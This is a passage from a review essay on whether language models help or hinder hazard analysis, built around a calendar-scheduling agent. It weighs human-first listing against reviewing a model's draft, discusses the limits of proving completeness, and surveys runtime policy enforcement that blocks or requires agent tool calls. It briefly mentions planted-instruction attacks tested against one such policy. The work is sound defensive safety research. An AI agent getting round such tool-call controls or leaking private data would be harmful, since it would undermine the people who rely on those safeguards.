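Some evidence on whether order matters comes from writing, which is very different from hazard analysis. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people recruited online for ideas to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the rest had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The group that started without GPT-4 finished with an average of 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for the other group, and their ideas overlapped less with the model's.

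The direction of the result fits Siddique's argument, but the difference in numbers just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). People who began alone also spent about 24 per cent longer on the task, so some of the gain may reflect extra work. And Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, which an auditor listing hazards does have to worry about.

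People may not need to work alone if the model asks them questions instead of suggesting hazards. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants refined an initial idea with a model's help. Their ideas became more alike when the model led the work or offered suggestions, and more varied when it asked questions. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* similarly instructs its model to say that it may have missed hazards in particular areas and to ask the engineer for more scenarios. But this request comes after the engineer has seen the model's list, and the model chooses which areas to name. For the calendar agent, a better question would be open-ended and come before any list, such as "Who could be upset by an email that this agent sends?"

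*Farsight* (2024) gives Siddique's critics their best evidence. The Farsight tool uses a language model to suggest uses of an AI application, the people it affects and the harms they might suffer. In a study, 42 people who build AI prototypes first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then examined a toxicity classifier using the full tool, a lighter version or a conventional written guide, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. On average, people who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, and those who had used the lighter version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer than they had at the start.

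Model-written entries also prompted new ideas during the task. One participant saw that both online moderators and hate groups might use the classifier, and added that moderators could receive death threats from the groups they silenced. More participants also considered people who never use an application but are harmed by it, such as the colleagues who receive the calendar agent's emails.

These results show that people can learn from a model's list to think more widely about the next system. Siddique's argument is about the harms people overlook in the system whose list they have just read. The study didn't show how many of those they overlooked, and it had no reference set that would reveal omissions. Its participants rated their experience of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average, so they probably had more to learn than a safety engineer would. An audit team could act on both findings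 by studying model-written lists for other agents as training and then listing its own agent's hazards unaided.

### When experts are scarce and miss things too

Asking people to go first assumes that someone has the time and skill to write a good list. Fraunhofer IKS's paper on reliable hazard identification says that expert workshops and repeated reviews become a bottleneck in hazard analysis as systems grow more complex. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that an AI company trying STPA assign one or two people to a single threat model. It says that even someone who works in system safety may need a few weeks to learn the method.

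A hospital trial shows how easily staff can fail to complete a risk analysis. Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, introduced a structured method to a children's department in Finland. Staff proposed 19 topics but completed eight analyses. They dropped seven topics for lack of time, although a completed analysis took only two to four hours of meetings. For those seven topics, staff would realistically have had either a model's list or none.

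Adam Shostack, an expert on threat modelling, similarly concedes in Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service* that a language model might improve security compared with no threat modelling, or with threat modelling by untrained people. But he adds that judging the output takes some of the same skill, and that models write persuasively confident text that is long enough to bore readers. Shostack + Friends' *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun* reports that nobody on a course about threat modelling with language models wanted to stop producing material and start evaluating it. A shortage of experts therefore makes it harder to review a model's draft, as well as to write a list.

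Making a model's help dependable also takes work. CfAA, a safety research centre at the University of York, argues that users of generative AI have to build a wider system around the tool to catch its failures, and that the effort may be similar to building custom software.

The other half of the reply is that Siddique's unaided person, who finds 85 per cent of hazards, may be unrealistically good. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' analyses with incidents involving the same two antibiotics. The teams had foreseen the types of failure behind 13 of 22 incidents, or 59 per cent. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. STPA's "not given" column covers such omissions, so the result supports a structured method at least as much as it supports a model. Hospital reporting systems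 catch only a small part of what goes wrong, so the true share that the teams foresaw could be higher or lower.

Students did worse in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, in which Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had teams of master's students analyse an online publishing system with STRIDE, a method that works through six categories of threat. In the main part of the study, ten teams found 1.8 valid threats an hour, not counting the time spent writing them up. About 81 per cent of their entries were correct, but they found only 36 per cent of the threats in the experts' reference set. The students did not seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that spent more hours did not find more valid threats, which is some evidence against Siddique's time factor, though ten teams are too few to settle the point.

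These people were not auditing agents, and each study used a different reference set, so the percentages can't simply replace Siddique's 0.85, but they do show how much the result depends on that figure. With the model still at 65 per cent and the other parameters unchanged, a person who finds 59 per cent alone reaches 0.67 by reviewing the model's list and 0.72 by writing their own list first. Reviewing no longer does harm, but writing first is still better. For a person who finds 36 per cent alone, reviewing gives 0.66 and writing first gives 0.56. Writing first is the better method only for people who can find more than about half of the hazards alone.

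Even so, weak analysts may lose nothing by writing their own list. In the formula, they lose by rejecting correct suggestions afterwards and by constraining the model's search. A team can reduce both losses by withholding its list until the model has finished, then requiring a reason for deleting any of the model's entries.

Separate lists are worth having when people and models find different things. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared human inspectors with ChatGPT and Gemini at finding usability problems in software. The inspectors found 57 per cent of the problems and the two models together found 70 per cent, but the models found fewer than half of the problems that the inspectors had identified. Given that overlap, the inspectors and models together found almost all the problems in the study, which suggests that the study counted only problems that one or the other had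 found.

### What a controlled study would have to measure

Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. Researchers could randomly assign people to list the hazards of the same tool-using agent by working alone, reviewing a model's draft, or writing their own list before seeing the model's. Each group would need the same number of people and hours, or the effect of extra labour could be mistaken for a benefit of writing a list first. The reference set of hazards would have to come from outside the experiment.

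The most important comparison is between the share of the model's missed hazards that reviewers find after seeing its list and the share that people find without seeing it. Both shares should be measured on the same hazards, because the ones a model misses may also be harder for people to find. If people working without the list also seldom think of the revealing appointment title, a reviewer's failure to add it is not evidence of framing.

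Researchers would also have to ask participants to think aloud or keep private notes, because a finished list wouldn't show that a reviewer thought of the clinic appointment and then dropped it. In the person-first group, they would count how many of the model's correct suggestions people accept. A single session might be misleading, since Siddique expects the narrowing to be strong at first, to weaken as engineers learn to guard against it, and perhaps to return as they grow complacent.

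The score should also count false entries. Siddique's formulas count only the hazards found, so a list of 20 entries and a list of 200 would score the same if they contained the same real hazards, even though someone would have to read 180 more entries in the longer list.

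## The case that no hazard list can be shown to be complete

A structured method or a person-first order may put more hazards on a list, but sceptics argue that nobody can show the list is complete, because a list with missing hazards looks just like a complete one. The argument applies whether a person or a model wrote the list. Software engineers developed it before language models existed, when people wrote all the requirements, the statements of what a system must do.

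Aerospace engineers have sometimes left gaps in software or its specification, with serious results. The textbook *Software Engineering*, in *12.2 Safety requirements*, describes an accident at Warsaw airport in which an Airbus's braking system failed. The inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified, but the specification did not allow for the rare situation that arose. NASA (2023) compiled 55 high-impact software incidents in aerospace and attributed 40 per cent of the errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. These failures don't show how often engineers leave something out, but they show that engineers with strong reasons to be thorough sometimes do.

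### What a machine can prove about a list

In *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, Zowghi and Gervasi (2003) draw on the software engineer Barry Boehm to distinguish internal from external completeness. A document is internally complete if it leaves nothing "to be determined" and refers to nothing undefined. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* calls such a document closed, meaning that it contains the answer to every question its contents raise. A document is externally complete if it includes all the information needed to define the problem. A hazard list is therefore internally complete if the analyst has dealt with every case the system model implies, and externally complete if the model and the list leave out nothing that matters in the world.

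Suppose a designer is deciding what the calendar agent should do when it finds a clash. The designer picks two conditions that seem to matter and writes a response for each combination.

| The user has agreed to the new time | Other people are invited | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Move the meeting and email every attendee |
| Yes | No | Move the event and send nothing |
| No | Yes | Leave the meeting and send nothing |
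| No | No | Leave the event and send nothing |

A program can prove that this table has no missing rows. If *A* stands for the user's agreement and *B* for the presence of other attendees, the program checks that

(*A* and *B*) or (*A* and not *B*) or (not *A* and *B*) or (not *A* and not *B*)

is true whatever the values of *A* and *B*. If the designer had forgotten the last row, the program would report exactly which case had no response.

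The clinic appointment falls under the top row. The user has agreed and Bob is invited, so the agent emails Bob, and the table doesn't restrict what the email may contain. The designer never considered whether the draft includes details Bob shouldn't see. Even if the designer now adds that condition, the program won't flag the old responses. A row that doesn't mention a condition applies whether the condition is true or false, so the four rows still cover all eight combinations.

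Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, includes this check among her criteria for robust software. Her group had developed a specification language, RSML, while writing the requirements for TCAS II, a system that helps passenger aircraft avoid collisions. Software tools can check RSML specifications for this mathematical kind of completeness. The checks ensure that the software always has a next step, but Leveson points out that they do not guarantee that the specification includes every assumption about the environment, or a response to every condition the environment can produce.

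Zowghi and Gervasi express the same limit in logic. Let *R* be the requirements, *S* the specification of how the software behaves, and *D* a description of the part of the world where it operates. Engineers try to prove that

*S* ∪ *D* ⊨ *R*

which means that the requirements follow from the specification and the facts about the world taken together. For the calendar agent, *S* might include the rule "email every attendee after each change", *D* the fact that the mail server delivers messages within a minute, and *R* the requirement that attendees promptly learn of changes. A proof would show that the specification omits nothing the requirements ask for. It would not show that the requirements themselves omit nothing.

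Engineers can check the requirements against something earlier, such as the customer's statement of what the business needs. Zowghi and Gervasi prove that if each revision passes set checks against the one before it, the final specification will satisfy the original statement. But they assume that the original statement is right. In their worked example, a security officer wants an automatic gate so that only authorised people can enter a building. A gate that never opened, or one that kept out the fire brigade, would satisfy that statement. A hazard analysis similarly starts from a list of losses. If privacy isn't on that list, the agent can still tell Bob about the clinic even when every later step is provably correct.

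Although neither can be shown to be complete, a list that has survived a determined search for missing hazards deserves more trust than one that nobody has examined, because finding a single missing hazard would have proved it incomplete. Leveson accepts that absolute completeness is probably unattainable and may be unnecessary in most situations. She proposes that a specification is sufficiently complete if it distinguishes acceptable software from unacceptable software on the properties that designers and customers care about. For a safety-critical system, those properties may come from a hazard analysis. This standard works for a specification, but it is circular for a hazard list, because the list would be judged against itself.

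### Old criteria as questions about the agent

Engineers can partly get round this limit by using questions based on past system failures. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) gives criteria for finding errors in the requirements of software that controls physical processes. According to Leveson, there were 26 at first, and the group derived many from basic control theory and past accidents and incidents. Engineers turned them into checklists for radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station, among others. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues) gives 16 questions in a plain-English version by Lutz. Several apply to the calendar agent with little change.

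One criterion is that the software needs a response to every possible input, including out-of-range values and inputs that arrive at the wrong moment. For example, an event might end before it begins, or the user might edit the calendar while the agent is moving a meeting. If the instructions cover neither case, the model will improvise.

An agent also needs a way to handle missing input. If it has offered to move Bob's meeting to three o'clock and the user hasn't replied, someone has to decide how long the agent waits, what it does after that, and whether a "yes" that arrives at ten past twelve still counts. The checklist covers all of these decisions, including the point after which a late input can no longer change the outcome.

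The timing criteria also cover the age of data. In Leveson's example of an aircraft's altitude switch, an altimeter reading becomes obsolete after two seconds, and if all signals stop, the software must treat the altitude as unknown. The calendar agent's data has no such time limit. The output of `list_events` stays unchanged in the model's input an hour later, even though Bob may have moved the meeting himself by then.

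Leveson's form for specifying an output has a field for reversibility, where the engineer names any command that undoes the output. The agent can reverse `update_event` by moving the meeting back, but none of its tools can recall an email. An analyst who has to leave the field blank for email has a reason to ask whether the user should see each email before the agent sends it.

Another of the checklist's questions might even have exposed the privacy hazard. It asks whether the software uses all the data that its sensors supply, because unused data suggests that the specification lacks some required function. If the calendar service marks each event as public or private and no rule for the agent uses the mark, an auditor who asks this question would notice the problem with the clinic appointment. This counts against the strictest sceptics, because it shows that a general question can reveal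 a hazard that nobody had in mind, though in this case only if the calendar supplies such a mark.

Experts have also found their own mistakes by applying the criteria, as Leveson did when she discovered that she had wrongly combined two sets of operating modes in her original specification of the altitude switch.

They are not complete either. By 2000 the group had nearly 60, and many of the later additions were about how people interact with computers and confusion about which mode a system was in. None of the 16 plain-English questions is about who will read an output, which matters more for an email than for a valve. One is whether the software always follows the same path on the same input, and an agent built on a language model often will not. A checklist for agents would need more questions, and its writers would also not know what was missing.

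### Limiting what the agent can do

If no one can show that a list is complete, a developer can try to depend on it less. Doshi and colleagues still use STPA to look for hazards, but they want guarantees about where data can go and when the agent may call each tool, even if these make the agent somewhat less autonomous and useful. They object to having a second model screen outgoing emails partly because someone would first have to anticipate the problem.

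Their design has four tiers of rules, and a component outside the agent would check every tool call against them.

| Tier | Effect | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses an unacceptable action | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Require | Demands an action | One email to each attendee after every `update_event` |
| Allow | Lets a safe action through without asking | The first notice to each attendee after a change |
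| Confirm | Asks the user about an ambiguous or high-stakes action | Including private information in an email |

The blocking rule restricts information flow by hiding all details of an event from anyone not attending it. Anything derived from those details is restricted at least as strictly, so "Moved because of a medical matter" is as private as the appointment title. Unlike a list of sensitive subjects, the rule also protects a job interview or a visit to a divorce lawyer that no analyst thought to mention. Someone still had to think of privacy to write the rule, but they didn't have to foresee each way to breach it.

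The requirement to email attendees is an ordering rule, and the two kinds of rule can conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer might block `send_email` whenever it follows `list_events`. But the agent has to list the events to find the scheduling clash, and then one rule requires it to email Bob while the other forbids it. Zowghi and Gervasi warn more generally that adding requirements to make a specification more complete can make it inconsistent. A machine can at least detect such a contradiction, since it has both rules.

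Doshi and colleagues modelled the design in Alloy as tools, steps and the messages between them, and labelled each message for confidentiality and integrity. A condition called `private_leak` becomes true if private data reaches an unauthorised tool. Without the policies, Alloy's analyser quickly found sequences that put private data into an external email. With the policies and confirmation steps, only harmless sequences remained, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants, so the agent could still do its job.

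The search covers only sequences up to a set length, and it examined a model of the design. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the component that would intercept a real agent's calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system without the length limit. Its policies permit, require or forbid tool actions, and a machine-checked proof shows that its code evaluates them correctly for every possible history of events. The proof covers only the policies as written. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, Leveson argues that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

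The rules can also fall short of the requirement behind them. Doshi and colleagues' privacy requirement covers personal reasons for a change, but their blocking rule, as written, labels event details. Suppose the user types "move Bob, I'm seeing a doctor" and never creates an event for the appointment. The reason comes from the conversation, so the label doesn't cover it unless the developer also labels the user's messages. In Zowghi and Gervasi's terms, the specification doesn't entail the requirement. Alloy would detect this gap only if someone had modeled the user's messages as a source of private data.

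### Refusing whatever nobody has permitted

A stricter approach is to block every action that the rules do not explicitly permit. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the sequences of tool calls that an agent may make to complete a task. The system permits a call only if it and the calls before it form the beginning of an allowed sequence. For the calendar agent, the policy might allow `list_events`, then `update_event`, then one `send_email` to each attendee. Emailing the week's events to a stranger fits no allowed sequence, so the system blocks it even if nobody listed that threat.

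The best practical answer to the sceptics' argument is to write down the steps an agent is permitted to take and forbid everything else, foreseen or not. A developer can do this for a narrow task because its steps are limited, whereas the harmful things an agent might do have no natural limit.

A system that only refuses disallowed calls can't prevent harm from an action that the agent never takes. Suppose the agent lists the events, moves the meeting and stops without emailing Bob. Those two calls are the beginning of an allowed sequence, so the system doesn't refuse them, and Bob still turns up at noon. Doshi and colleagues' rule that an email must directly follow each change helps only partly. A component that intercepts calls can refuse any other call until the email has been sent, but it can't act if the agent makes no further call. The developer also needs a timer that raises an alarm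 if the email isn't sent, or ordinary code that sends it. Some policy languages can't express a requirement to act later. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an earlier system whose policies can require a past condition "but not a follow-up action".

Someone also has to think of each duty. The calendar agent's rule protects attendees, so an interpreter who is booked for Bob's meeting but isn't on the invitation isn't notified. Refusing actions by default can't fix this, because the list is missing something the agent should do. Once strict permissions are in place, auditors therefore need to give more attention to actions the agent fails to take.

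Permitted actions can also do unlisted harm. An agent that is allowed to call `update_event` might use it to move a job interview to make room for a coffee. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes rules about the order, timing and sources of tool calls from rules about the meaning of free text, which its kind of checking cannot enforce. *Sapien* sends questions about meaning to a language model that acts as a classifier. This brings back a fallible judge, which can also be much slower than a fixed rule that takes microseconds to check. *NOMOS* (2026) rebuilt a system in which a model checks each call that changes something, and found that simulated airline customer-service runs took 74 per cent longer on average.

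Somebody also has to write the list of permissions. *NOMOS* says that in an earlier system with four handmade checks, the bottleneck "simply moves from the model to the policy engineer". Models can draft the policies too. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model read the user's request and the tool definitions and proposed two candidate policies, which the researchers checked by hand. They also identified missing policies for ten requests and gave these to the model as examples. An omitted permission is usually less dangerous than an omitted hazard, since the agent fails to do something useful and the user notices, but an omitted restriction on a permitted action is as hard to spot as an omitted hazard.

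### When labels are wrong or too strict

Information-flow rules depend on accurate labels. Doshi and colleagues propose that each tool should declare what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes such annotations optional and advises treating tools as untrusted. A company can probably rely on labels for tools it built itself, but an agent that gets tools from an open market needs another assurance, such as certification.

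A missing label is safer if the software treats it as missing. Leveson required every variable describing the controlled process to include the value "unknown" and to start with it, because many accidents had followed from false assumptions about a system's state after a restart. *APPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by treating results from a tool without labels as "Unknown" instead of giving them a default. Doshi and colleagues propose that an "unsure" label trigger a question to the user. Neither precaution helps when a label is wrong but not marked as uncertain. For example, if the user adds a colleague to the clinic appointment by mistake, the rule treats that colleague as entitled to its details.

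Correct labels can be too restrictive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule under which data may leave the system only if every recipient may read it. Suppose the user and Bob may read the details of their meeting, but only the user may read those of the clinic appointment. Once `list_events` has put both into the model's input, anything the model writes could draw on either, so the cautious label keeps only the readers they share:

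{user, Bob} ∩ {user} = {user}

The system now refuses to send Bob any email, even one that reads "The meeting is at three". *Optimizing Agent Planning* warns of this problem, noting that an agent's label "can quickly become too restrictive". Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or letting it use approved templates without asking. Templates work well for a calendar agent, but they don't let it negotiate a new time by email, which was Doshi and colleagues' reason for using a language model.

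Safety rules do not always interfere so much with an agent's work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a rule that lets an agent read any file but blocks `send_email` once both sensitive data and untrusted input have reached the model. None of five attacks with planted instructions succeeded, and the agent completed its harmless task in all five trials, though five trials of one task are few. The rule is also lenient because it targets attackers. If the user typed in the clinic appointment and the system trusts Bob's invitation, no untrusted input is present, and the rule allows the email about the clinic.

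Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with a specific task, because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state precise safety requirements. *Sapien* is more flexible because its policies can contain placeholders, which the system fills with newly generated rules while the agent runs. Nobody can review those rules before the audit, so the auditor has to examine how the system generates them.

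## How many hazards models miss when experts check their lists

Whether people should list hazards before seeing the model's list depends largely on what share of the hazards the model finds. Siddique assumed that it finds 65 per cent. By Siddique's formulas, reviewing a model's draft works better once the model finds more than about 91 per cent. Researchers have compared model-written analyses with expert work on water heaters, satellites, banking systems, chemical plants and cars, but apparently not yet on a tool-using agent. Any estimate for agents is therefore extrapolated from other systems, and most of the comparisons measured something other than the share of hazards found.

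### Correct entries and missing hazards

Suppose a model lists ten hazards for the calendar agent and an expert accepts eight. The list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct, is 80 per cent. If the expert's own list has 16 hazards, including those eight, the model has found half of them, so its coverage is 50 per cent. A model can raise its precision by listing only obvious hazards, but its coverage then falls. The students who used STRIDE also produced mostly correct entries but had low coverage.

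Precision is easier to measure than coverage because an expert only has to read the model's list. To measure coverage, an expert has to analyse the system independently and somebody has to match the two lists. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a workflow that drafts about 200 rows of a hazard worksheet in 20 minutes. They rely on experts' opinions of the drafts because few industrial reference analyses are available. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a paper on medical devices, names hazard coverage as an open challenge and calls for reference analyses by experts.

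Having the experts' own lists may not be enough to measure how many hazards a model misses. In *AUSPEX*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) tested a tool at the bank JP Morgan Chase that uses GPT-4-Turbo to draft threat models from architecture diagrams. For each of eight real banking systems, they asked a bank expert who had already analysed the system by hand to judge the tool's list. The experts rejected 85 of the 246 threats as false positives, leaving about 65 per cent correct. But the team could not use the experts' own threat models as a reference, because experts at the bank did not work in a standard enough way.

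That 65 per cent happens to match Siddique's assumption about the share of hazards a model finds, but it doesn't support the assumption, because the tool might have found nearly all the threats in the experts' own models or fewer than half.

Even precision depends on how the question is asked. The bank's experts rejected 85 threats but agreed that 16 of them were realistic. They may have meant that such attacks happen, but not to the system they were reviewing.

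### Early tests with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. In each question, they named a control action and a way it could go wrong, then asked whether this could cause a particular dangerous event, such as water leaving the tank at over 90 °C. They judged that 64 per cent of the answers contained something correct and useful, and that 59 per cent contained something incorrect. The share of useful answers fell as the heater became more complex, from five of six for the simplest version to 25 of 44 for the most complex.

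This design could not reveal missing hazards, because the questions already included the action and the event. In preliminary trials, ChatGPT had mentioned other dangers unprompted, such as the water freezing. Diemert and Weber then added a sentence telling it that there were no other dangerous events.

Siddique cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 wrote. That figure, too, does not count any that the model omitted.

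In 2024, Thomas checked for omissions by giving ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook* and asking for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. The reference list, taken from earlier analyses by people, had three hazards: harmful emissions, an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, and failure to collect or return the mission's data. After two hours and 22 prompts, ChatGPT's final list had two hazards. It found some of the reference entries only after coaching and missed others in every iteration.

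Much of the difficulty was that ChatGPT kept listing failed components, such as a faulty thermal control system, as hazards. In STPA, the hazards should be dangerous states of the whole satellite. Thomas used simple prompts and thought ChatGPT would probably improve.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, got better results. They compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT listed with those in published expert analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. When the researchers asked for a whole STPA at once, ChatGPT missed some of the experts' entries but added others. When they took it through the steps one at a time, it found everything in the published analyses and more, even if nobody corrected its answers.

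This supports using a structured method, but the reference was easy to match. For the command to brake, the published analysis lists only four unsafe control actions, roughly one for each of STPA's four types. One is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard." A model could generate that from the four types with little information about cars. Both analyses were also public, so ChatGPT may have been trained on them.

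Qi and colleagues also describe ChatGPT's results as "more conservative and less comprehensive", but this compares prompts, not ChatGPT with experts. On the electricity system, a prompt that spelled out STPA's format yielded an average of 1.5 fewer correct unsafe control actions per control action than a general prompt, though the share of entries that were correct was six percentage points higher. Working through the method in order seems to help coverage, then, while a stricter format for each answer may reduce it.

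### Similar wording and invalid scenarios

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same diagram of pipes and instruments. They compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet, of which about seven to 13 would be valid at those rates.

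The two results are compatible because text can resemble an expert's without being true of the plant. "The agent tells Bob about the clinic" and "the agent tells the clinic about Bob" contain the same words but describe different hazards that need different tests. Worksheets also share a lot of standard vocabulary, which can raise the similarity score of even a poor one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a list is correct and even weaker evidence that it is complete.

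*Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* reports one of the few explicit coverage figures, and it is much more favourable. The paper's system combines STPA with failure mode and effects analysis for robots that help people take apart products such as electric-vehicle batteries. The best version, which used GPT-4.1 with retrieved documents and a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), reached a hazard recall of 92 per cent. That is just above the level at which reviewing a draft is the better option under Siddique's formulas.

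The same version scored 68.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with its reference. People writing independently about the same hazards seldom use such similar wording, so the system and the reference probably drew on some of the same material. Looking up known hazards is a sensible way to write a list and should also work for familiar agent risks such as planted instructions, but it helps less with a new combination of tools whose hazards nobody has documented.

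### Threats that experts find and novices don't

An average coverage figure can also hide which entries are missing. Suppose a reference list for the calendar agent has ten threats, seven that a novice would think of and three that only an expert would. A model that finds only the first seven scores 70 per cent, even though it misses all three threats that require an expert.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six model-based tools on two applications that use biometric authentication, such as face or fingerprint recognition. The study compared the resulting 56 threat models with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats.

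This pattern is worrying for an audit team that uses a model because it has no expert. The team's reviewers would probably think of the novice-level threats anyway, and they are the least likely to notice that other threats are missing. In Siddique's terms, the blind spots of the model and the reviewers would overlap more than the formulas assume.

The benchmark gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, because the tools' results differed partly because of the reasoning ability of their underlying models. But the prompting approach mattered about as much, so a newer model in a badly designed tool may still do poorly.

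Other comparisons are less detailed but also find weaknesses. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) without human help. FRAM studies how normal variation in linked activities can combine to cause harm. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or followed up its own earlier outputs. That failing is serious in STPA, because naming a loss in the first step helps prevent it only if later steps trace it to particular actions.

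*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* includes 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, no model exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at identifying hazards. Siddique mentions a study that found significant variability between categories of hazard. Siddique credits it to Bharadwaj and colleagues, but it appears to be by Dokas (2026).

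### Newer models and missing context

Most of these studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and some of their findings are probably out of date. The ChatGPT model that Thomas used could not keep to STPA's format for a hazard, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 completed a full analysis in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. But a correctly formatted list can still omit hazards.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its 3,000 cases come from real car projects in which certified safety engineers analysed one malfunction, unintended drive force, in many driving situations. Each model received a situation and three worked examples, and had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the answers against the engineers' versions. On a sample of 180 outputs,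 its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers.

The models nearly always identified the people at risk, scoring at least 0.956 out of 1. They did far worse at describing how the situation led to the accident, where the best score was 0.200, or 1.8 on the judge's scale of one to five. They tended to leave out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote only that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle in front.

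That low score may somewhat understate the models' ability. The paper's summary of this case gives the distance but not the slope, so the engineers may have had information that the model wasn't given. The same thing can happen in an agent audit if someone knows that a secretary shares the calendar but forgets to include it in the description.

A hazard entry can lack context that a tester needs, even when a scorer counts the hazard as found. "The agent sends an unsuitable email" loosely covers the clinic disclosure, but a tester working from that entry might not think to put a sensitive appointment in the calendar. The tester could send a dozen ordinary meeting notices, find nothing wrong and mark the entry as tested.

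Wu and colleagues gave the models the malfunction, so they didn't test how many malfunctions the models would have thought of. Their results do show that models can underrate hazards. Car makers rate each hazardous event to decide how strict the safety requirements must be, and the lowest rating calls for no special safety measures. The models wrongly gave this rating to 14.9 per cent of the events that deserved a higher one, and to 41.0 per cent when they were asked to write out their reasoning first. An audit team that tests only the hazards a model ranks highest could therefore miss a serious one that the model had identified.

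The models' ratings were poor, and sometimes worse than those from a few simple rules that Wu and colleagues based on facts such as the speed difference between two vehicles. On the overall rating, these rules beat five of the 18 combinations of model and prompting style. The study is better evidence about current models than the water heater or satellite examples, but it covers a single malfunction and does not include the models released in late 2026.

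### Asking more than once

An easy way to find more is to ask several times and combine the answers. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, tried this on an early part of STPA. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, list the sensors, controllers and actuators described in 100 patents. A single query found 65.6 per cent of the components on average. Combining four differently worded queries raised this to 92.1 per cent, with most of the gain coming from the early queries.

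If every query had the same independent chance of finding each component, four queries would miss only

(1 − 0.656)⁴ = 0.014

or 1.4 per cent of them. They actually missed 7.9 per cent, more than five times as many. The queries must therefore have tended to miss the same components, and asking a fifth or sixth time would do little to recover those. Chen and Fleming attribute the levelling-off to the ambiguity of natural language.

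These figures are for components rather than hazards, but an analysis that leaves a controller out of the diagram also misses that controller's unsafe control actions. The task was also easier than listing an agent's hazards, because the patents contained all the answers. Repeated queries can recover the user who approves emails if the agent's documentation mentions that approval, but they are much less likely to reveal a human assistant with calendar access whom no document mentions.

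### How far to trust the experts' lists

A model's score also depends on whose list is used as the reference. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will build five different fault trees, with different levels of detail. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) warns that experts' reference models can contain omissions or disagreements. It instead scores tools on applications with known, deliberate flaws.

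Two engineers reviewed each of Wu and colleagues' cases and agreed about 90 per cent of the time before a senior colleague settled their differences. Their agreement is reassuring about the quality of each entry, but it gives little evidence about whether two engineers starting from blank pages would list the same hazards. Both were reviewing the same text, and people can agree on an entry that neither would have thought of alone.

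A coverage score is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. If a model finds 60 per cent of the hazards on one expert's list, and a second expert working alone also finds 60 per cent, the model has matched a competent colleague, even though its score looks poor on its own. The 40 per cent it missed then partly reflects how differently experts work. This comparison is possible in Mollaeefar and colleagues' study, which used several human baselines, but not in Lee and colleagues' study, which used a single expert worksheet.

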